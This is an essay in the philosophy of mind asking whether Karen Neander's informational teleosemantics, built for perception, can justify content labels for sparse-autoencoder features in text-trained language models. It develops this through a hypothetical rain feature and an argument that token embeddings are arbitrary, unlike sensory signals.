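# Does perception-based informational teleosemantics apply to features learned from text?

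## Mental content, functions and features in language models

Informational teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes an inner state, such as a perception, represent one thing rather than another. On these theories, a state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to, or of carrying information about. Karen Neander developed the approach most fully, but she offered it only for sensory and perceptual states. Large language models also have inner states, and researchers now label them by the million, describing one as about a bridge and another as about a US state capital, even when the model learned only from text. The question is whether a theory built for perception can justify those labels.

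### Content and error

The content of a mental state is what the state represents, or is about. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses the example of a person who sees a cab coming and gets out of its way. The person's mental state is about the cab, even though the state is in the head and the cab is in the street. Some contents are whole situations, such as that a cab is approaching. Others are smaller, as when the concept *dog* has dogs as its content.

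Smoke goes with fire but isn't about fire in this sense, so content requires more than a connection. The usual test is whether a state can be wrong. A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on the rest, and a state that could never be false on a cloudy day would not be that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the common view that a capacity for misrepresentation is essential to genuine representation. Content determines whether a state is correct or mistaken, so anyone who proposes a content for a state must say when that state would be wrong.

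Asking what a state represents involves two questions. The first is about status, or what makes something a representation at all. Martínez notes that most cognitive scientists accept that some activity in the visual system represents something, while almost nobody thinks that the color of a neuron does. The second is about content. Given that the activity of place cells (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot) represents something, why does it represent places and not days of the week? An answer to one question need not answer the other. Someone might be sure that a state inside a language model represents something but be unable to tell what, or know exactly which texts activate it and still doubt that it represents anything. Philosophers have focused mostly on content, but both questions arise for language models.

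### Why information is not enough

An obvious way to explain a state's content is by what causes it. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two uses of "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor rang them by mistake and it isn't. Philosophers now call the kind of connection between spots and measles natural information. Roughly, a state carries natural information about something when that thing causes it or reliably varies with it.

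*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines the idea strictly. A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if the probability of *s* being *F*, given the signal and whatever the receiver already knows, is 1, and would be less than 1 without the signal. Dretske required a probability of 1 partly because information would otherwise be lost along a chain. With a threshold of 90%, for example, B may be 91% likely given C, and A 91% likely given B, while A is less than 90% likely given C. On this definition, false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. Looser definitions require only that the signal raise the probability of what it signals.

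Neither version allows for error. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, but one evening a small fox causes it. This is intuitively an error, but foxes are now among the state's causes, so the theory implies that its content was *cat or small fox* all along and that Joan is right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the cause of each apparent error becomes another disjunct in the content. Requiring only a probabilistic link does not help. A state that makes a cat likely makes a cat or small fox at least as likely, so ranking candidate contents by correlation would tend to favor the wrong one.

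A natural repair is to say that a state represents only what causes it in good conditions. The rings of a tree stump, for example, give the tree's age provided that no severe drought or fire interrupted its growth. Martínez objects that such provisos seem arbitrary. If scientists choose the conditions under which brain activity counts as tracking color, their theory describes what the activity represents for them, when it should describe what the activity represents for the animal.

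### Functions that can go unperformed

Biological functions set a standard of performance that nobody has to choose. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects are useful, since a doctor can listen to the sound, but the heart's function is to pump, so a heart malfunctions if it stops pumping but not if it is just unusually quiet. On the account that most teleosemanticists favor, an item's selected function is whatever past items of its type did that led selection to preserve the type. Neander's 1991 version ties this to natural selection and the fitness of ancestors.

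This notion is useful for a theory of content because an item can have a function and fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a man whose damaged pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function because of what such glands did in the past. If its function were defined by its present abilities, the damaged gland would no longer have that function, and so could not malfunction.

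Suppose that Joan's visual system has the function of producing a certain state in response to cats. When a fox triggers that state, the system is not performing its function, so the state is mistaken and its content does not include foxes. Dretske gives a similar account of learning. A child whose teachers show her birds and non-birds, and correct her mistakes, acquires an inner state whose function is to register birds. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the state has occurred without performing its function, and she has a false belief.

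Writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Neander's work thinks this borrowing from biology is legitimate because biologists constantly appeal to the difference between normal functioning and malfunction. But some philosophers hold that biology can do without a notion of malfunction, and others would reduce malfunction to what is statistically unusual. Those who accept selected functions also disagree about which processes produce them. Evolution is the standard source, but Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, allows for cultural selection, Dretske for conditioning, and Justin Garson for any process that retains some items over others, such as selection among connections in the brain. Whether training a neural network also produces selected functions is disputed.

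Functions make error possible, but they do not always settle where along a causal chain the content lies. Dretske illustrated this problem with ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which pull them down toward oxygen-free water. A bar magnet held above the bacteria makes them swim up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, but not if their function is to indicate magnetic north. Philosophers call the nearer item on such a chain (the magnetic field) *proximal* and the farther one (the oxygen-free water) *distal*.

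### The system that makes a state and the system that uses it

Any representation involves at least two systems with selected functions. One produces the representation, and another, which Millikan calls the "consumer", uses it. Teleosemanticists disagree about which system's function determines the content.

Their standard example is the frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses its view, the frog's visual system goes into a certain state, which triggers the tongue to snap. Millikan starts from the user of that state, the tongue machinery. She asks what had to be present for snapping to feed frogs in the way that preserved this machinery, and the answer is food. So the state means something like *frog food here*, and a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet has misrepresented it. Neander starts from the producer of the state, the visual system. A frog's eye is not sensitive to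 nutritional value, so selection cannot have favored it for responding to that. On her account, the state means *something small, dark and moving*, and a frog that snaps at the pellet has represented it correctly, even though it isn't food.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) argues that a signal's content depends on how its user responds to it. His example is vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Even if clouds and airplanes set off most eagle calls, he argues, the call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up is suited to eagles and helps only when one is there. Looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal, so selection could preserve a call that is false most of the time. He applies the same analysis within a single brain, where one part of the visual system detects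 edges and another uses its output to build up representations of whole objects. The monkey example would be a problem for a theory that defines a signal's content by what usually triggers its producer, though a producer-based theorist can reply that the usual triggers may differ from the ones selection favored.

### What a text-trained model does

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers. The connections between units have adjustable numbers called weights. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how it works in roughly these steps.

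Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up a learned list of numbers, the token embedding. At this point the list is the same wherever the token occurs. The layers then revise it. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into every token's list some information from the other tokens, weighted by relevance, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the list for "it" comes to reflect "class". A second part of the layer computes further on each list separately. After the last layer the model turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

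$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Given "To be or not to", a trained model should put most of the probability on "be".

The weights come from training. In pre-training, an optimization algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over a body of text that is often trillions of words long. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, first on sample prompts with good responses and later on people's rankings of its answers, to favor helpful and honest ones. In a text-trained model, the inputs and targets are all text, with no input from sensors such as cameras or thermometers. Many current systems also train on images or sound, but the text-trained model is the hard case for a theory of perception.

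The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner call it, is the inference that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot represent anything else. This inference ignores fine-tuning, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Selection for reproductive success shaped eyes, for example, but eyes do not detect reproductive success.

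### Features and how researchers find them

As a model processes text, its units take on values, called activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in those activations that responds to one kind of thing in the input. In language models, a single unit typically responds to a jumble of unrelated things, so it is hard to find features by looking at single units, as researchers once hoped to do. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) gives superposition as the leading explanation: the network encodes more features than it has units, so each feature is spread over many units that also take part in other features.

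The common tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of the first. It has a very wide middle layer, sometimes of millions of units, and its training penalizes it for using more than a few of them at once. Without the penalty it could simply copy its input. With it, the network has to rebuild each activation from a small selection out of a large dictionary of directions:

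$$\mathbf{h} \approx a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

Here **h** is the activation, each **d** is a direction, and each *a* is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which applies such tools to the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, calls each **d** a feature. Hundreds of features are active at a time, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. People or other models then label each feature after inspecting the passages that activate it most.

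Two kinds of evidence can support a label. Researchers test whether an activation carries information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read off some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They test whether the model uses that information by changing the activation and observing the effect. For example, erasing information about grammatical number makes a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude. When they forced it to a high value, Claude kept talking about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod cautions that such steering is somewhat artificial, since it usually drives a feature far above any level it would otherwise reach.

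A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the original activation exactly, and studying its features cannot reveal what the reconstruction leaves out. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the effectiveness of sparse autoencoders as still under debate. In its experiments, a standard sparse autoencoder matched a set of known concepts less well than one trained directly on those concepts.

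Even a perfect tool would leave a problem for a theory of content. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, counts a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This correlation is natural information, and the example of Joan's fox showed the limits of such information. Millière and Buckner make the same point about probes and interventions. Together, these methods can establish that a model has some information and relies on it, but they cannot by themselves establish that the model's state could be *wrong*. That requires a theory that supplies a standard of correctness, typically from a history of selection. This is also why *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) warns readers to be rigorous about what a feature's "meaning" amounts to in systems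 that have no senses.

### The rain feature

Suppose researchers find a feature in a text-trained model that becomes active when a passage says that it is raining in a named town. "It has been pouring in Bergen since dawn" activates it, and so does a line in a letter about getting soaked on the way to the market in Leeds. When the feature is active, it makes words like "umbrella" more probable later in the text. The researchers label it the rain feature, but it is difficult to say what it is about.

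A feature that responds to text saying it is raining in Bergen might be about words, so that its content is that a term for rain and a term for a town have occurred in a suitable arrangement. It might be about the writer having claimed that it is raining in Bergen. Or it might be about the weather in Bergen.

The three candidate contents differ in when the feature would be mistaken. A correspondent might report rain in Bergen on a dry day, and the feature would become active as usual. It would be correct if its content concerned the words, which are there, or the writer's claim, which the correspondent did make. The model would have misrepresented something only if the content concerned the rain. If the feature became active at the sentence "It is raining in Bergen" in a phrasebook, it would be correct about the words but mistaken about a claim, because nobody is making one. If it became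 active at a passage about snow, it would be mistaken on all three.

Information alone does not determine whether the feature represents the rain, the report or the words. Dretske observes that the sound in a listener's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and also, nested inside it, the information that someone is pressing the button. Rain, report and words form a similar but less reliable chain, because correspondents lie and novelists invent. On his strict definition, then, an active rain feature does not carry the information that it is raining. On the looser definitions, it carries information about every link. If the feature has a selected function, that function might determine which link it represents. The producer would be the layers that compute the feature, and the user would be the later layers that raise the probability of "umbrella", but it is far from clear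 that either has the function of dealing with anything beyond text. The feature may also have no content, in which case "rain feature" is a convenient label for a pattern that tracks a kind of sentence.

According to Neander's formula, a sensory-perceptual representation is about whatever its producing system has the function to produce it in response to. The formula may not apply to a model that has received only text, because such a model may have no sensory-perceptual representations. If it does apply, we could treat the model's layers as the producing system, in place of the visual system, and ask what they have the function to respond to.

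## Neander's theory and why it stops at perception

Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, set out her theory in full. It is naturalistic, which means that it explains content using only the kinds of things that the sciences already recognize, in this case functions, causes and relations of similarity. CT, its basic formula, deals with the functions and the causes. Let R be a sensory-perceptual representation, which is an event of some type in a sensory-perceptual system S. Then:

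> R's content is *there's C* if and only if S has the function of producing R-type events in response to C-type events, and of doing so in virtue of their C-ness.

### The parts of the formula

R is an event, such as a burst of firing in a group of brain cells. Its content depends on its type, so a burst with an unusual cause has the same content as others of its type and can therefore misrepresent. The content takes the form *there's C*. If a visual system goes into a state RED in response to red things, RED means that there is red in the part of the visual field that the relevant pathways serve.

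S is the system that produces R. The formula does not mention whatever uses R afterwards, such as the frog's tongue machinery.

The function in the formula is a response function, and some philosophers have doubted that such functions exist. A selected function is normally an effect, and a state's cause is not one of its effects, so Millikan and Papineau concluded that no function of a representation could concern its causes. Neander replies that to respond to something is to do one thing because another thing caused it, and that selection can favor responses. Martínez's review of *A Mark of the Mental* gives the example of the pineal gland, which secretes melatonin that makes an animal sleepy. Many animals do better if the gland secretes melatonin when the light dims, rather than when it brightens or at random. Selection could therefore favor glands that respond to dimming by secreting melatonin,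 and that response would be their function.

Neander's notion of information is much less demanding than Dretske's. One event carries information about another if the second caused the first, regardless of probabilities. This helps her answer an objection from Millikan, which Neander reports in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A correlation between RED and red things holds across a whole population, and one person's visual system cannot have the function of making sure that other people's visual systems produce RED only when red is present. But it can have the function of responding to red. Neander also does not require that our ancestors' visual systems produced RED only when red things were present.

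Martínez thinks Neander claims slightly too much here. A gland may have the function of producing melatonin at night, but it doesn't follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Its function is to cause sleepiness. Neander can reply that when she says a state has an "information-carrying function", she means only that the system has the function of producing that state in response to something. But then, as Martínez points out, Millikan already accepts functions of this kind, such as that of the device that varies a chameleon's skin color to match what it is sitting on. Neander and Millikan agree about which functions exist but disagree about which of them determine content.

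The clause "in virtue of their C-ness" distinguishes between properties that occur together. Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu illustrate this. They are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. The mutants enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at red flowers or the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason selection favors the mutation. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means something like *fewer snorf this way*. On CT it means *red*, because the mechanism that produces it was sensitive to red and never to the absence of snorf.

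The clause also deals with the philosophical puzzle about "grue", a made-up property. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observed it before 2040, or else is blue. Every green thing that shaped the evolution of color vision was also grue. Neander answers that grueness made no difference to the response. A visual system that responded to grue as such would have to change its behavior in 2040, so it would need some way to track the date.

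Martínez objects that the clause makes content only as definite as facts about causes, which aren't very definite. What counts as the cause often depends on why someone is asking. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. The scientists who first described the frog's bug-detecting cells wrote about a system for detecting a bug within reach. If their description is a fair causal claim, CT allows the content *bug* after all. The same doubt applies to the rain feature, since one could say that the model responds to rain by responding to sentences about it.

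The toad's prey detector is Neander's main worked example. When an earthworm crawls into view, the T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire, and the toad turns toward the worm and snaps. Collier (2018) describes the circuit in *Seeing Past Causes*. Three kinds of retinal cell feed two intermediate groups, one that excites the T5.2 cells and one that inhibits them, and the balance makes the T5.2 cells sensitive to wormlike shape and movement. Neander takes their content to be that there is a small, elongated object moving in the direction of its longest axis. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads and isn't their prey, but it triggers the T5.2 cells and the toad snaps at it. On CT the toad has made no perceptual mistake, because the worm is long and thin and moves lengthwise. It would be a mistake if an experimenter made the same cells fire with an electrode.

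CT alone allows too many contents along a causal chain, because a visual system that responds to cows by responding to the light they reflect has the function of responding to both. Neander therefore adds a distality principle. The system has the function of responding to cows by responding to light, but not the reverse, so its state represents the cow. The principle only chooses among contents that CT already allows.

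### Perceptual and nonconceptual

The theory's stated target is nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representation. Such a representation is a state of a sensory or perceptual system that a creature can be in without having the concepts that describe what the state represents. The toad meets both conditions because its T5.2 cells belong to its visual system and it can represent motion along an axis without having the concept of an axis.

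A state can be sensory or nonconceptual without being both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* lists three areas where philosophers have proposed nonconceptual content: perception, processing below the level of the person, and the minds of animals and infants who seem to have no concepts. Of these, only perception is sensory by definition. A motor command that sets the angle of the wrist as someone reaches for a cup may represent that angle without the person having any concept of it, but it is not a perception. Some philosophers also think that perception itself draws on concepts, as when a driver sees a red octagon as a stop sign.

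So showing that a feature in a language model is nonconceptual would not be enough for Neander's theory to apply, because the feature could still be like the motor command, a representation that no sense produced. Showing that the model's input counts as sensory would not be enough either, because a feature in a later layer might still be more like a concept than a perception.

CT includes the perceptual condition, but the nonconceptual condition comes from Neander's account of what the theory is for. If a perceptual system produced a conceptual state, the formula would assign it a content, but Neander never set out to defend that assignment. Collier instead restates CT as a formula for nonconceptual states and omits the perceptual condition. Some features of a text-trained model might qualify under that wording, which is a reason to use Neander's.

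Neither condition comes with a test. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, observe that a full theory of perceptual content would also need an account of when a representation qualifies as sensory-perceptual. This gap hardly matters for toads and people, since nobody disputes that eyes are sense organs, but we can't apply CT to a language model without first deciding whether its representations qualify.

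### Why Neander stopped there

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, made famous the problem of how mental states can be about anything, which philosophers call the problem of intentionality. Neander aimed to "solve the part of Brentano's problem that is within reach". She thought perception was within reach partly because the things we perceive cause our perceptions of them. Many thoughts are not caused by what they are about. Tomorrow does not cause our thoughts about it, and unicorns have never existed to cause any. Water poses a different difficulty, because someone can have the concept of water without being able to detect that it is H₂O. A causal theory of all mental content would have to explain these cases, while a theory of perception can leave them for later. Kim Sterelny was similarly cautious. He limited his own theory to innate representations and expected "appalling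 difficulties" for anyone who applied teleosemantics directly to human beliefs and desires.

Her main positive argument, which she calls the methodological argument, starts from the practice of cognitive science. Cognitive scientists explain seeing, hearing and remembering as information processing, and they constantly appeal to functions that can fail. For example, they learn how normal vision works by studying people whose vision is impaired by brain damage. So cognitive science already attributes functions of carrying and processing information to parts of the brain. Information has a basic kind of aboutness, and functions make error possible, so a function to carry information has both things a theory of content needs. Neander concludes that cognitive science supports informational teleosemantics.

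Neander uses the same approach to decide what a perceptual state represents. On the information-processing view, the brain must extract what vision represents from what the retinas supply, and it must represent visible features, such as shape and motion, before it can infer invisible ones, such as whether something is edible. She therefore argues that the toad's visual state represents something with a certain shape and motion, because that content explains how the circuit works and the content *toad food* does not.

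Mendelovici and Bourget, reviewing the book in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* (2019), object that the methodological argument does not show that information and functions are either sufficient or necessary for intentionality. The pineal gland illustrates the doubt about sufficiency. By Neander's definition, its secretion of melatonin has the function of carrying information about dusk, but few people would say that melatonin is about dusk.

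A defender of Neander can reply, in part, that the methodological argument supports a kind of theory, and that much of the case for her particular version rests on how it handles hard examples. Mendelovici and Bourget grant that it plausibly handles the six she discusses. CT also applies only to states that are already sensory-perceptual representations, so neither melatonin, which isn't one, nor a source of intentionality outside perception would be a counterexample to it.

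But this reply saves the formula by assuming that R is a representation, and Neander says little about what makes it one. She briefly suggests that a representational system is one that evolved so that relations among its states match relations among things in the world. Mendelovici and Bourget find it unclear how this applies to states that have content according to CT but don't belong to such a system. Even if a layer of a language model had a response function, CT would not let us infer that its states are representations, since pineal glands have response functions too.

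Mendelovici and Bourget's deeper complaint is that cognitive scientists and ordinary people may not be talking about the same thing. Neander introduces her subject with familiar cases, such as tasting coffee or remembering a white beach, but then develops a theory suited to unconscious processing in the brain. They think color shows the mismatch. CT implies that our color perceptions represent ways in which surfaces reflect light, but introspection gives no hint of reflected light, and violet and red look more alike than their reflectances are. Neander accepts this implication, which her critics think is wrong. They conclude that she may have explained what cognitive scientists mean by representation without explaining the aboutness that puzzled Brentano.

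That more limited success would still help researchers study language models. A researcher who labels a feature "rain" usually wants to explain how the model processes text, which doesn't require claiming that the model's states resemble the experience of rain.

How far scientific practice can settle disputes about content is controversial. Collier notes that Jörg-Peter Ewert, who mapped much of the toad's circuit, writes of prey detection as well as of shape and motion. In Collier's view, the content *prey* is needed to explain why the toad snaps, while the content *wormlike* explains how its visual system works. He therefore replaces Neander's causal notion of information with one on which a state has the function of varying along with something, and he accepts that the T5.2 cells have both contents. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, a 2026 conference abstract,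 raises a general doubt about testing theories of content against the contents that scientists explicitly assign or those that philosophers reconstruct from scientists' explanations. If research on the toad can support either side, it can't settle the dispute as fully as Neander wanted.

Neander distinguishes derived intentionality, which a state gets from other states with content, from original intentionality, which it does not. Her last reason for starting with perception is her assumption that most intentionality derives from nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations "and perhaps some core concepts". (Some psychologists believe that people are born with a few basic concepts, which would be core concepts in this sense.) If the assumption is right, a theory of perception explains the foundation of most other intentionality.

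Nobody has shown in detail how the derivation works. The simplest idea is that people build complex concepts out of simpler ones, such as BACHELOR out of MALE, ADULT and NOT MARRIED. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that applying this idea to most concepts requires either a principled distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, or the view that each concept's meaning depends on all the others. They thought neither was workable. Some philosophers reject their argument, and some psychologists hold that children must somehow develop sophisticated concepts from simple ones. Neander's encyclopedia entry describes accounting for the derivation as the greatest challenge for theories of limited scope, including her own.

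### Dretske's limit and Millikan's lack of one

Teleosemantics doesn't have to stop at perception, and Dretske at one stage made learning the boundary instead. He had concluded from the case of magnetic bacteria that content is indeterminate when a creature has only one fixed way of detecting something. In 1986 he proposed that determinate content requires the ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates the proposal with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and might then learn their smell. Its inner state can't be about any fixed list of sights and sounds, because learning can always add to the list, while the thing detected is still the snake.

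Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every animal's list is eventually complete. Innate perceptual systems also seem capable of error without any learning. By 1988 Dretske appears to have no longer required learning for content in general, only for the kind that can explain behavior.

Dretske's 1986 view, then, applies well to a creature that keeps learning but only doubtfully to one with largely innate perception, which is nearly the reverse of Neander's emphasis. A language model learns everything it does, so at first it seems to fit Dretske's view better. But developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights before releasing it. The model then resembles Loewer's dead animal, since training can no longer add new triggers for its rain feature. Dretske might appeal to triggers that the model could have acquired, a reply that Loewer considered and was unsure about. Dretske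 also hoped to build more sophisticated representations out of simple sensory ones, so his theory does not obviously extend to a system without senses.

Millikan aimed at a general theory from the start. As the later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, she applies one account to perceptions, beliefs, animal signals, sentences and maps. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at that place and time, so the splash means danger there and then. The account does not require a sense organ to produce the signal, or danger to cause it. So a thought about tomorrow poses no special problem, and the rain feature is not outside the theory's scope merely because it came from text. The theory does require that selection has adapted a producer and a consumer to each other, and that the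 consumer's success depended on rain.

Because her theory is this general, Millikan can't set hard cases aside. She accepts that the kimu represent safety from snorf, though they may never have seen one. Critics have also objected that the frog's state might seem to mean *food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby*, since a frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from any fly if a crow is about to eat the frog. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no signals that carry information about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing states that correspond to such a condition. Her reply is close to Neander's own reason for denying that the frog represents food.

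Garson thinks that generality is itself a merit. If a slight change would let an analysis of biological functions cover the functions of artifacts too, he prefers the wider analysis because it shows what the two have in common. He makes this point against Peter Schulte, who, like Neander, confines his account to sensory-perceptual representations. By Garson's standard, Neander's limit would be a fault if some wider theory did equally well on perception. It is not clear that Millikan's theory does, since it assigns a different content to the frog's representation, one that Neander would say is wrong.

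### What the limit implies

Suppose that the rain feature is not a sensory-perceptual representation. People could draw three different conclusions from Neander's theory: that it leaves the feature's content open, that the feature has no content, or that its content derives from perceptual states somewhere else. The logical form of CT supports only the first of them:

$$\text{If } R \text{ is sensory-perceptual, then } \big(R \text{ represents } C \iff S \text{ has the function of producing } R \text{ in response to } C\big)$$

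When CT's "if" clause is false, CT is true regardless of the rest. The rain feature could therefore have a response function or content without the other, and CT would still be true. The "if and only if" applies only when the "if" clause is true, so CT is not a complete account of content, though the phrase makes it look like one.

Someone who concludes that the feature has no content needs another premise. The most direct is that only sensory-perceptual representations have content. Neander did not believe this, and it would imply that people cannot think about tomorrow. A more plausible premise is that all content belongs to sensory-perceptual representations or core concepts, or derives from them. The feature would then have no content if it was not a core concept and derived no content from any such state. But even this goes beyond Neander, who assumed only that *most* intentionality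 has this source. The methodological argument cannot supply the missing premise either, if Mendelovici and Bourget are right that it is compatible with other kinds of original intentionality. So anyone who cites Neander to show that text-trained models represent nothing is relying on a claim she did not make.

It would be equally wrong to delete "sensory-perceptual" from CT and apply what remains to every representation, because the result is a different theory that would need its own defense. Thoughts about tomorrow would be a counterexample to it, because tomorrow cannot cause them. The restriction excludes such cases from CT, so anyone who removes it has to deal with them in some other way.

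The feature might instead get its content from other people's perceptions, since many of those who wrote the training text had seen and felt rain. This would take at least two steps. The word "rain" would have to get its meaning from the thoughts of people who use it, which many philosophers accept, and the feature would then have to get its content from the word. But while English speakers share a convention about what "rain" means, no convention covers a direction in a network's activations. Researchers who later call it the rain feature have given their label a meaning, but this doesn't give the model a representation of rain, just as counting a stump's rings doesn't give the tree a representation of its age.

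A person who has never seen snow can learn about it from books, but that person has felt cold and seen white. The idea that concepts like BACHELOR are built from simpler ones explains how a single mind might combine such materials. Extending the derivation from one mind to another requires the further premise that a system can acquire the content of other people's words by learning to respond to them. CT neither implies this premise nor rules it out.

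The content might instead derive from the model's own perceptual states. This would fit Neander's picture best, since the rain feature would depend on the model's simpler states much as a person's thoughts would depend on perception. It requires an account of how later states build on earlier ones, and it requires the model to have some perceptual states. The layers of a text-trained model have only token embeddings to start from, and if those aren't a kind of sensory input, it is hard to see what else in the model could be.

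## Whether token embeddings count as sensory input

Neander's theory includes no test for what is sensory, so to decide whether token embeddings qualify, we have to start from what a language model's input stage does and what people have required for something to count as a sense.

### From a string to a row of numbers

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The model then uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a row in a table.

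*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes byte pair encoding, the method behind most current tokenizers. Before training a model, developers run an algorithm over a large body of text. It starts from the smallest units, such as single letters, and repeatedly merges neighboring units that often occur together, recording each merge as a rule. The tokenizer splits new text by starting from the smallest units again and applying the rules in order of priority until none fits. Common words usually become one token and rare words several, but the rules are based on frequency, not grammar. In the tokenizer of the model Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the rules build "Infrastructure" from the unit "rastructure", which is also a token.

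The model card for *gpt-oss*, a family of models that OpenAI trained on text alone, lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A token's number is only a label. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a token as an element of a discrete dictionary, and any set of symbols of the right size could stand for the elements. In practice, tokens that the tokenization algorithm built early tend to have low numbers, so the numbers are loosely related to frequency. But the model uses the numbers only to find rows of the embedding matrix, and never adds, compares or multiplies them.

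The embedding table has one row for each token, and in a real model each row is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them along with the model's other weights. The rows carry no information about word order, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out. Models get that information separately, for example from a second list of numbers that is unique to each position.

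### A table with three tokens

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and rows of only two numbers:

| Number | Token | Row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | (0, 2) |
| 2 | cat | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | rain | (1, 1) |

The tokenizer turns the text "the rain" into the numbers 1 and 3, and the model looks up their embeddings, (0, 2) and (1, 1). The next layer receives these embeddings but not the numbers 1 and 3.

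Now renumber the tokens so that "rain" is 1, "the" is 2 and "cat" is 3, and put the rows in the new order. "The rain" becomes 2 and 1. Row 2 is now (0, 2) and row 1 is now (1, 1), so the next layer receives exactly what it received before. The same holds for a table of any size. Let **e** be a list with a 1 in the place of the token's number and 0 everywhere else, and let *E* be the table. Fetching a row is then the multiplication **e***E*. A renumbering is a matrix *P* that shuffles the places in **e**, and reordering the rows to match turns *E* into *P*ᵀ*E*. The two changes cancel:

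$$(\mathbf{e}P)(P^{\top}E) = \mathbf{e}(PP^{\top})E = \mathbf{e}E$$

The model also predicts tokens by number, so its outputs need the same renumbering. After that, nobody could tell the two models apart by using them.

A photoreceptor differs from a token embedding because its response varies with a physical magnitude, the intensity of light. More light changes the response more, up to a limit, and lights of nearly equal intensity produce nearly equal responses. Cells further along find edges by comparing the responses of neighboring receptors. If the pairing of intensities with responses were shuffled, so that dim and bright light had similar effects and medium light a very different one, this comparison would no longer show which side of an edge was brighter. A language model doesn't depend on the order of its token numbers in this way.

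Token numbers differ from sensory signals because they are arbitrary, not because they are digital. A digital photograph also stores brightness as whole numbers, but a pixel with the value 200 is brighter than one with 199, so shuffling the values would ruin the picture. Smell is a harder case for the contrast, because the types of receptor in the nose have no obvious order. Even so, each type's response varies with the concentration of a chemical, and similar chemicals tend to excite overlapping sets of receptors. Token numbers have neither property. However, training may give related words similar rows in the embedding table, so only the step from string to number is arbitrary.

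### What makes an input a sense

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) considers whether text could be a sense for a language model. It distinguishes three strands in the ordinary notion of sensing: senses provide input from the outside world, they involve a rich kind of experience, and they involve analog or iconic representation. (An iconic representation resembles what it represents, as a picture does.) Seeing normally has all three, but any of them can be absent. Visual imagery needs no input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor need not use analog representation.

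A language model's text input therefore counts as a sense if any input system does, but arguably not if a sense requires rich experience or analog representation. In the slides for an earlier debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), Chalmers said that models of this kind have text inputs but "not human-style senses".

Chalmers adopts a definition on which any one strand is enough, so text input counts as a sense. He chose this broad definition to be generous to his opponents, who claim that thinking requires sensing, since that claim is easier to defend when more things count as sensing. That is not a reason to use it when asking whether a theory of perception applies to text.

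Chalmers also raises a puzzle about models that process both text and images. Both kinds of input reach the model as sequences of binary numbers, and an image file can in principle be spelled out as text. It would be odd if a model had sensory representations when it processed the file but not when it processed the spelled-out version. Chalmers leaves the puzzle open but leans toward saying that a text-only model could have sensory representations when it processes such text. Even then, the embedding table would not be a sense, because it handles a spelled-out photograph the same way as a shopping list. Anything sensory about the photograph would have to arise in later layers.

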